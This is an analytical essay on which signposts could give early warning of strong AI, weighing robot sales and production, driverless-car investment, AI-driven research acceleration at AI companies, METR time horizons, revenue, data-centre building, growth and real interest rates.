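Repeat orders are the simplest check on whether robots are useful. A company may buy one robot to try it out or for publicity, but it is unlikely to order two hundred more unless the first was useful. The evidence for humanoids is poor so far. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts production at more than 20,000 that year, up from fewer than 2,000, while real-world use rose by just 10%. Most of the robots went to research and data collection. In May 2026, Controls, Drives & Automation's *Humanoid robot revenue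 to reach $15bn by 2035* attributed demand to small deployments, subsidies and strategic partnerships.

Some companies buy humanoids to collect training data, which is a bet on better software, so expected software improvements could explain part of the rise in spending. Very little of the rise shows that robots are profitable to use. Even repeat orders may come from laboratories, so a forecaster needs to know what customers do with their robots as well as how many they buy.

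Investors grew more enthusiastic about humanoid robots while factories were not buying many more ordinary robots. According to Deloitte, annual sales of factory robots stayed at about half a million from 2021 and passed 600,000 only in 2025.

Another check is how long robots work without remote assistance. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports some of the best figures, which come from DYNA Robotics. One DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help and a 99.4% success rate. The company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. The reported speed, about 60% of a person's, looks generous. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which implies that the person in the comparison took about a minute.

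Remote assistance matters because of its effect on the price per task:

cost per task = (hourly cost of robot + hourly cost of human help) / tasks per hour

Suppose a napkin-folding robot costs $30,000 and works 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years. Over those 18,000 hours, it costs $1.67 an hour, ignoring repairs and electricity. Suppose also that human help costs $20 an hour and the robot folds 35 napkins an hour.

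| Who does the folding | Cost per napkin |
|---|---|
| Robot with no help | 5 cents |
| Robot, with one person looking after ten | 10 cents |
| Person who folds one a minute | 33 cents |
| Robot, with one person watching it all the time | 62 cents |

In this example, halving the robot's price would save about 2 cents a napkin, while removing its full-time minder would save 57 cents. A fall in robot prices is therefore much less informative than a fall in the price of finished work, unless investors are subsidising the work.

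### Cruise, Argo AI, Uber and Waymo

Driverless cars have already had an investment boom, so they can be used to test how well investment predicts success.

| Company | Investors and valuation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's driverless-car unit | Toyota, Denso and a SoftBank fund put in $1 billion in 2019, at $7.25 billion | Uber sold it in 2020 |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen; more than $7 billion in 2019 | Its owners closed it in 2022 |
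| Cruise | General Motors, SoftBank, Honda and Microsoft; $30 billion at its height | General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024 |
| Waymo | Alphabet and outside investors; $30 billion, then $126 billion in February 2026 | Serves 15 American cities |

Investors once valued Cruise and Waymo at about the same amount, so an outsider could not have used their valuations to predict which would survive. The two companies still looked alike in mid-2023, when Understanding AI published *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated*. Both were preparing to enter new cities. General Motors had expected to spend $2 billion on Cruise in 2022, and Cruise was aiming for $1 billion in revenue in 2025, which would have required roughly a fiftyfold expansion. Within months, Cruise lost its California permits. Waymo grew fiftyfold instead, from about 10,000 trips a week to half a million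 by October 2026.

Investment was also a poor guide to timing. It was high years before many people could hail a driverless car, and it was falling in 2022, shortly before Waymo's fastest growth. Some of that fall had little to do with the technology. Interest rates were rising and Ford was cutting costs. Alphabet, which made nearly $60 billion in profit that year, could afford to wait. Uber's unit never recovered after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

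Investors were arguably right about the industry as a whole. Waymo's valuation in February 2026 was more than twice the combined valuations of the other three companies in the table. Someone who had spread her money across all four might have done well, depending on when she bought, even though three failed.

This is possible because a high valuation doesn't require a high probability of success. Leaving aside interest and the value of a company that fails:

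valuation = probability of success × value if it succeeds

If success would make Figure worth $1 trillion, a valuation of $39 billion implies that investors see only about a 4% chance of success. They could double that valuation because they now believe the market is twice as large, without expecting useful robots any sooner. Total investment could likewise rise because investors expect a larger market or because they expect useful robots sooner.

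### What robots could do in early 2026

Forecasters can also look directly at what robots do. Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks for their economic importance, for whether the skills involved would be useful elsewhere, and for whether there was enough evidence to judge. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots now in use. For each task, they took the best robot of any shape and examined its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places, which they call transfer. They then assigned the task to one of five levels:

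| Level | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture | Cook simple meals | – |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects | Water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash | – |
| Validated in the lab | Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Fold laundry; tidy a bedroom | – |
| Pilot use | – | – | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
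| Full commercial use | Pick and place varied items | – | Inspect things underwater |

Robots do best where their surroundings are controlled or small errors don't matter. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability is above 99% in warehouses, where companies can arrange everything around the machine.

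The main obstacle is getting robots to transfer skills to unfamiliar objects and places. Most demonstrations show a robot doing a task it practised, with the objects it practised on. The start-up Physical Intelligence has gone further, with robots that folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. They reached 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. This is progress towards Newman's milestone of a robot that does the laundry in an unfamiliar house, but folding is only the last part of that job. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the much higher failure rate in its title from Stanford's AI Index. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, since folding T-shirts is among the easier things a household robot might do.

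Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain think this is not the main problem, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But even then, a robot can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is at most 2.5 times slower. Speed matters less in a home, where the robot can work while everyone is out.

These ratings may soon be out of date. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of difficult robot tasks admits that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected turning a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both without one. These were breakthroughs in what robots can do, but the robots weren't reliable, succeeding on average only about 52% of the time on his tasks.

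The review also explains why rising sales may be weak evidence about general AI. The jobs that robots already do commercially are simpler than the hardest household and industrial tasks, and purpose-built systems do them well. Every leading company working on those hardest tasks uses a foundation model. In a test by the Toyota Research Institute, such a model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task, across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. Sales would be better evidence if customers started buying one robot for many jobs.

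### General models in control of robots

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested for Anthropic whether the abilities of general-purpose AI models carry over to robots. The models had to control arms, a four-legged robot and a humanoid in simulation, and a real four-legged robot. In some tests the model chose each movement itself. In others it wrote a control program, trained a controller, or supervised a policy, a separate neural network already trained to move the robot.

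Direct control mostly failed, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model chose its next move. On simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, the models succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time. No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could give only one every few seconds.

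The models did far better when they supervised a policy, but on the standard kitchen tasks the policy alone did even better. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, overruled the policy too often. On three added tasks that the policy could not do at all, several models had some success, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Simple aids also helped. When Mythos Preview controlled the arm directly on ten of the kitchen tasks, a pointer that reported the object it was on and its distance raised the success rate from 6% to 32%.

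The models failed at some basic tasks with the real robot. None could walk it once around the office corridors. While looking for a table, Grok 4.1 Fast saw one reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped it.

These tests have two advantages over spending as a signpost of strong AI. Researchers can repeat them with every new model, and the results are direct evidence of whether progress in general AI carries over to physical work. Some of it has so far. Newer models were consistently better at using policies, but less consistently better at direct control. If a later model could reliably supervise a cheap policy, existing robots would become more useful before robotics spending rose.

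### A general-purpose robot for under $20,000

In mid-2026, 112 Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot would be commercially available before 2030. To count, the robot must be able to learn new tasks from video and cost less than $20,000.

The price requirement is easy to meet. Unitree's G1 humanoid already costs $13,500, though 1X's home robot Neo, at $20,000, is just too expensive to qualify. The answer will depend on what counts as general-purpose and as learning from video. The page lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that make a yes more likely, so the 74% forecast may partly reflect an expectation of lenient judging.

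A yes would also be limited as evidence, because forecasters already expect it. By Bayes' rule, an event can multiply the probability of strong AI by at most 1 divided by the probability of the event. For someone who accepts the 74% and starts with a 30% forecast of strong AI:

highest possible new forecast = 30% / 0.74 = 41%

Her forecast would reach 41% only if strong AI were impossible without such a robot. It could change more if no such robot appeared. The same applies to valuations. Metaculus forecasters expect about 4.5 robotics companies to be worth more than $100 billion before 2032, so the first few shouldn't surprise anyone who trusts that estimate.

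LEAP has also surveyed its panel about robotics. The panel's AGI forecasts are separate from its answers about robotics, because the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for the panel only in terms of non-physical work.

### How fast could robot production grow?

If AI made robots able to do most manual work, somebody would still have to build them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how long this would take if demand were almost unlimited and ordinary people still ran the factories. They started from production in 2025:

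| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

They distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny number, and because most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

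Denain and Rivière then looked at what happened to production when demand for other complex products suddenly jumped. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, including Soviet tanks, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Production of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar demand shock would raise its growth to between 3.2- and 5.1-fold a year, which they estimate would double production every five to eight months. If the shock came at the end of 2027, manufacturers would be making 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030.

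They then checked this against the time and floor space that factories require. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is realistic in China if money isn't a constraint. A new plant in the West usually takes two years or more, though converting a car factory can take less than a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories.

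The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and the humanoid in their estimate uses six:

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Even this is optimistic, because it leaves no planetary reducers for four-legged robots or anything else. But reducers don't need the extreme precision of computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand suddenly surged.

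Their final estimate for humanoids is lower than the historical cases suggested. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. They don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which could eventually speed up production.

To recognise a surge, a forecaster also needs to know what growth to expect without one, and analysts disagree about that. Bank of America projects shipments of 1.2 million humanoid robots in 2030, while Interact Analysis expects just over 700,000 in 2035.

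### Would the money come before or after strong AI?

Purchases of robots for ordinary work would probably lag behind strong AI. As with driverless cars, AI might master mental work first and then help engineers improve the machines, and companies would order millions only after that. Even if the software were ready at once, 10 million humanoids a year would be very few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Someone waiting for robots to become common could notice strong AI several years late.

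Spending on factories and parts could come earlier. A company that expects to sell a million humanoids in 2030 has to start building factories by 2028 or 2029, depending on the country, and its suppliers have to expand too. Under existing plans, reducer capacity would grow about fourfold by 2030. If suppliers began building for a tenfold increase, they would presumably expect far more useful robots.

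Companies that order robots could be wrong about how soon the robots will be ready. In 2018 Waymo ordered 62,000 Chrysler minivans, apparently because it thought it was ready to expand. Five years later its commercial fleet still had only hundreds of vehicles. Investment in start-ups can come even earlier than large orders, and the history of Argo and Cruise suggests it produces more false alarms. Repeat orders for productive work are more reliable because the customer has already seen what the robots can do, but that also means they give less warning.

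## Could strong AI arrive before these signposts, and what would show it sooner?

AI could come to do most mental work, including research on AI itself, while streets and factories look much as they do today. Anyone waiting for driverless taxis in every city would then recognize strong AI too late. Ajeya Cotra of METR expects something like this. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that she thinks that by the early 2030s AI will beat the best human experts at any task they can do remotely from a computer. AI could then automate physical work within a year or two.

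If she is right, the number of cities with driverless taxis in 2030 might be the same as in a world where strong AI is fifty years away, so it could not serve as a warning. This is more plausible because AI has managed research mathematics before driving in all weather. The objection matters less to people whose definition of strong AI includes physical work, but even they would want to know early about AI that can do research, since it might quickly automate the rest.

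### Will there be a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that no event will make people agree that AGI is close. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People take their cue from others who look calm, and they are afraid of looking foolish.

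A fire alarm solves this problem by making it clear to everyone that they can leave the building without embarrassment. It can do this without being strong evidence of fire. Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an alarm is weaker evidence than smoke coming from under a door.

Yudkowsky thought nothing would give early warning of AGI, partly because technologies can seem decades away until just before they arrive, even to the people building them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. A MetaFilter reader discussing Yudkowsky's essay objected that AI had the opposite record, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to distrust experts' estimates of how far away a technology is.

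Past candidates for an alarm support him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving cars as tasks that many people once thought would show AGI was imminent. People never widely agreed on any of them, and AI's success at them did not persuade most people that AGI was near.

Katja Grace replied in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, that fire alarms are the wrong way to think about the public conversation. People have come to take other dangers, such as climate change, seriously without a single moment that made it acceptable. Evidence accumulated, people argued about it, and concern became more respectable. The students in the smoky room had only a few minutes and mostly kept quiet, whereas people have been discussing AGI for decades.

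Grace's reply seems right about how opinion changes, but it doesn't show that opinion will change in time. It is easier for something to serve as a signpost than as a fire alarm, because a forecaster can apply Bayes' rule to any evidence she can see without waiting for others to agree with her.

### What companies can keep to themselves

An AI company can keep its best model secret, at least for a while, which would be impossible with a large taxi service. Cotra points out that companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, so they could be using a much stronger one internally. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the leading company is so far ahead that it can keep its best model internal and still release the best products on the market. Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule,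 perhaps every three months.

The gap already exists on a smaller scale. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several harmless explanations, including that Anthropic built the model for specialised internal work.

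Unreleased models can also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the latest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate. The internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once but otherwise continued at its old rate, which Mowshowitz says someone could argue from public models alone.

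### Automation of AI research

Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. The most thorough outside study of this acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data.

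METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

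The public data call for caution because different ways of analysing them gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave only 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Forecasters can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

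**From faster progress to faster researchers.** Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the overall figure is uncertain.
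2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then the rate of improvement is proportional to (labour × compute)^½, and researchers' labour has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. New ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Keeping up the new pace might therefore take about 10 times the labour.

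Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. But the second step depends heavily on assuming that labour and compute matter equally. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, equal weights imply 6.3 times the labour, but a labour weight of 0.7 implies only 3.7 times.

The staff's reports are also weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind and found that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A later trial pointed the other way, though Mogensen and Stockton report problems with its methods. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

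**Code is only part of research.** Kwa (2026) and his readers discussed why a large increase in code need not produce an equal increase in research. If programming takes a share *s* of a researcher's time, and AI makes it *k* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If programming takes half of a person's working time and becomes eight times faster, that person works 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, they could only double their speed unless AI also helped with the rest of their work. So the share of code that AI writes, which The Decoder puts at over 90% for Anthropic, is less informative than it sounds.

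OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents finish complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four- to eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

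OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rate will rise, even if the agents haven't improved, when researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of that work, and it will fall when researchers trust them with harder work. OpenAI said in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday. But high-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

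**The share of Anthropic's research led by AI** is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the research by mid-2027. However, Anthropic's own models rated the work, so a change in how they rate it could be mistaken for a change in who leads it.

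**Code that AI both writes and reviews** is the measure Cotra prefers. She wants to know what fraction of changes to a company's internal software were written and reviewed mostly without people. Nobody publishes this. The Decoder reports that human review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests that the fraction was still limited. The fraction could rise because AI had proved more reliable or because a rushed company had become careless, and a strict safety policy could keep it low however good the AI was.

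In LEAP's survey on AI research from late 2025, the median expert expected the best model's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a public programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them. Anyone can check such a score, but a test that small can't measure progress precisely.

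These questions would turn the five measures into signposts:

| Measure | Latest value | Who can see the evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | Will METR estimate before 2029 that Anthropic is progressing at least four times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025? |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided | 46% at OpenAI | OpenAI | Will OpenAI report at least 80% for any month before 2029? |
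| Research and development that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic | Will Anthropic report at least 50% for any month before 2028? |
| Code that AI mostly writes and mostly reviews | Not published | Each company | Will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI report before 2029 that this covers most of a month's changes to its internal code? |
| Hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro | 33% when the institute reported its survey | Anyone | Will a model solve at least 90% of a quarterly set before 2028? |

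The first four questions can resolve to no simply because a company or METR stops publishing, so a forecaster should also estimate the chance of that, or treat the question as void if it happens.

Even a threshold that a company chose for itself can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy sets one that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, or when the company expects it to, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible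 that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models.

Reactions to METR's findings also fit Yudkowsky's argument. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts because he had expected the findings.

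### The length of task that AI can complete

METR also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. A horizon of three hours means the model should succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours, however long the model takes.

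The horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP began a survey on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, so one model had made nearly all the progress expected over eight months. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public.

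METR found in 2025 that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the time to get from 3.1 hours to 8 would be:

7 × log(8 / 3.1) / log 2 = 9.6 months

That would be early 2027, and companies have released several stronger models since May, so even the superforecasters' date looks late unless METR can no longer measure the horizon. To measure it, METR has to find tasks that are long enough and pay experts to do them. Abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure", according to the title of an article on METR's home page.

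Outsiders can see the results, and METR can repeat the test on any publicly available model. The main weakness is that the tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much paid work lacks. An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace someone for a day, because a day's work depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing instructions. A suitable question is **whether METR will report an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any AI model before 2029**. Forty hours, a working week, is long enough that a yes would mean more than the continuation of a well-known trend.

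### Revenue and computing investment

Revenue is harder to dismiss than test scores. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year.

This apparent acceleration could happen without any company's growth rate rising. Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Checking each company separately would show whether any of them is accelerating.

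More recent figures are less impressive. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months. Many outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but according to Axios, that figure had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. This $20 billion accounting difference is large enough to change conclusions about AI revenue.

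Audited accounts would help, and Anthropic will have to publish them regularly once its shares are publicly traded. **Will Anthropic's audited revenue for 2028 be at least three times its revenue for 2027?** Revenue will probably rise somewhat before strong AI arrives, since companies will pay for systems that can do only part of a job. But a price war could reduce revenue even as AI did more work, and a company that kept its best model for its own research would earn nothing from it directly.

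Computing investment comes earlier, because companies have to build data centres before they can use them. It is also the one physical change that AI would require even if it worked only on computers. Large data centres need land, buildings and electricity, so neighbours and utilities can notice them, and they show up in satellite images. The largest type, known as hyperscale, had 36 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI research. The survey's median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which implies growth of about 17% a year.

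As with robotics, this money shows what investors expect, and they can be wrong. Hyperscale data centres also do ordinary work such as storing photographs. A question could ask whether the building is running ahead of the experts' forecast: **Will the International Energy Agency estimate that hyperscale capacity reached 92 gigawatts by the end of 2028?**

### Productivity, employment and growth

If AI did most mental work, the effect should eventually show up in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, meaning a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth. Whether one happens depends on how easily computers can replace other things in the economy. If they can replace workers only up to a point, the work they can't do limits growth. If they can replace workers almost completely,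 machines can produce more machines, and growth keeps accelerating.

Nordhaus proposed tests for whether a singularity is approaching. For example, productivity growth should speed up, and a growing share of national income should go to owners of capital rather than workers. Most of the tests failed on his data, so he concluded that a singularity was not near. That data predates ChatGPT, so the tests are now more useful than his conclusion.

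*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2%. Even in a scenario of rapid progress, with AI better than people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected growth of only about 4% a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, due to AI.

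If the experts are right, growth is a poor signpost. A forecaster would have to tell 4% growth from 2.5% using figures that move by more than that difference in a recession and that statisticians revise for years. The study also found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. Weak growth in 2030 could therefore mean either that AI progress had stalled or that the optimists had overestimated AI's effect on the economy.

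Employment figures are also hard to interpret. LEAP's survey on AI research reports that people with up to a year of experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. Some panellists blamed AI for the drop, and others blamed the wider economy.

Governments publish GDP statistics on a schedule, and anyone can check them. **Will the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's first full-year estimates show real GDP growth of at least 4% in both 2029 and 2030?** Requiring two years in a row helps rule out a brief rebound. But a yes couldn't come until early 2031, and by then a forecaster would probably have learned as much from other measures.

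### Real interest rates

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed an indicator that anyone can look up daily. The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. They argued that it should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer more. In a simple model of the economy:

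real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *γ* × growth rate

Here *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is 1.5%, the rate is 2.5%. Growth of 20% a year would raise it to 21%. Long-term real rates in 2023 were far below that, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

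The argument is much stronger against near-certainty than against moderate probabilities. Suppose that, if transformative AI comes, growth will be 1.5% a year for ten years and then 20% for twenty. A bond that pays out in thirty years would be almost worthless to its rich owners in that world, so its price today depends mostly on the world where AI doesn't transform anything. Averaging the bond's value over the two worlds gives these rates:

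| Probability of transformative AI | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 9.5% |

If investors gave transformative AI a 10% chance, real interest rates would rise by only about a third of a percentage point, and a change in government borrowing could easily hide a rise that small. The rate on thirty-year American inflation-protected bonds rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to around 2.5% in late 2025. That is weak evidence that investors expect transformative AI, since governments were borrowing heavily and central banks were buying fewer bonds.

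Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried a sharper test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, when AI news should have mattered more than usual. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the model above, that means investors became less optimistic about growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or vast wealth less likely. The releases may have disappointed them, but other news in those weeks may also have lowered yields, and there were few releases to study.

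A large rise in real yields would still be worth noticing, so a forecaster could ask: **Will the thirty-year real yield that the US Treasury publishes average at least 4% in December 2028?** She would then have to rule out other causes. Even then, she would learn only what bond traders believe, and they have no access to the redacted evidence either.

### How the rivals compare with taxis and robots

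The ratings assume that strong AI means mental work only. If it included driving and housework, taxis and robots would come less late.

| Signpost | How early? | How clear? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Probably late | Clear, with detailed rules | Yes |
| Robotics spending | Investment early, purchases late | Depends on what counts as a robot | Partly |
| Automation of AI research | Probably earliest | Each company has its own definitions | Hardly |
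| Length of tasks | Early | Clear while METR has long enough tasks | Yes for released models |
| AI companies' revenue | Somewhat early | Depends on accounting rules | Yes, once audited |
| Computing investment | Early, with a risk of false alarms | Fairly clear, though not all of it is for AI | Mostly |
| Growth and employment | Late | Clear numbers with unclear causes | Yes |
| Real interest rates | Early if traders are right | Clear numbers with unclear causes | Yes |

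Task length is the best overall signpost for now. The automation of AI research would be a better one if companies disclosed more about it. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI speeds up their own development, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor measures like its own from inside the company.

Cotra discusses two other arrangements. In one, companies would report to a third party that published only an industry-wide figure, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess whose numbers were whose. In the other, companies would report confidentially to a government agency, as banks do to a central bank. She doubts that a small agency could interpret the evidence quickly enough, because researchers are still working out which measures matter and need to argue about them openly. She also asks how governments could have persuaded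 people to accept measures against COVID-19 if only officials had been able to see the case counts.

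## How accurate have forecasts of signposts been?

In 2016, machine-learning researchers expected robots to be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and AI to match the best contestants in the Putnam mathematics competition by about 2050. By late 2026, AI had passed the Putnam milestone, but robots were still slow at folding laundry. The record only partly supports the idea that physical milestones come later than forecast and mental ones earlier, because much of the pattern depends on who made the forecasts and how far ahead they were looking.

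### Brooks's scorecard

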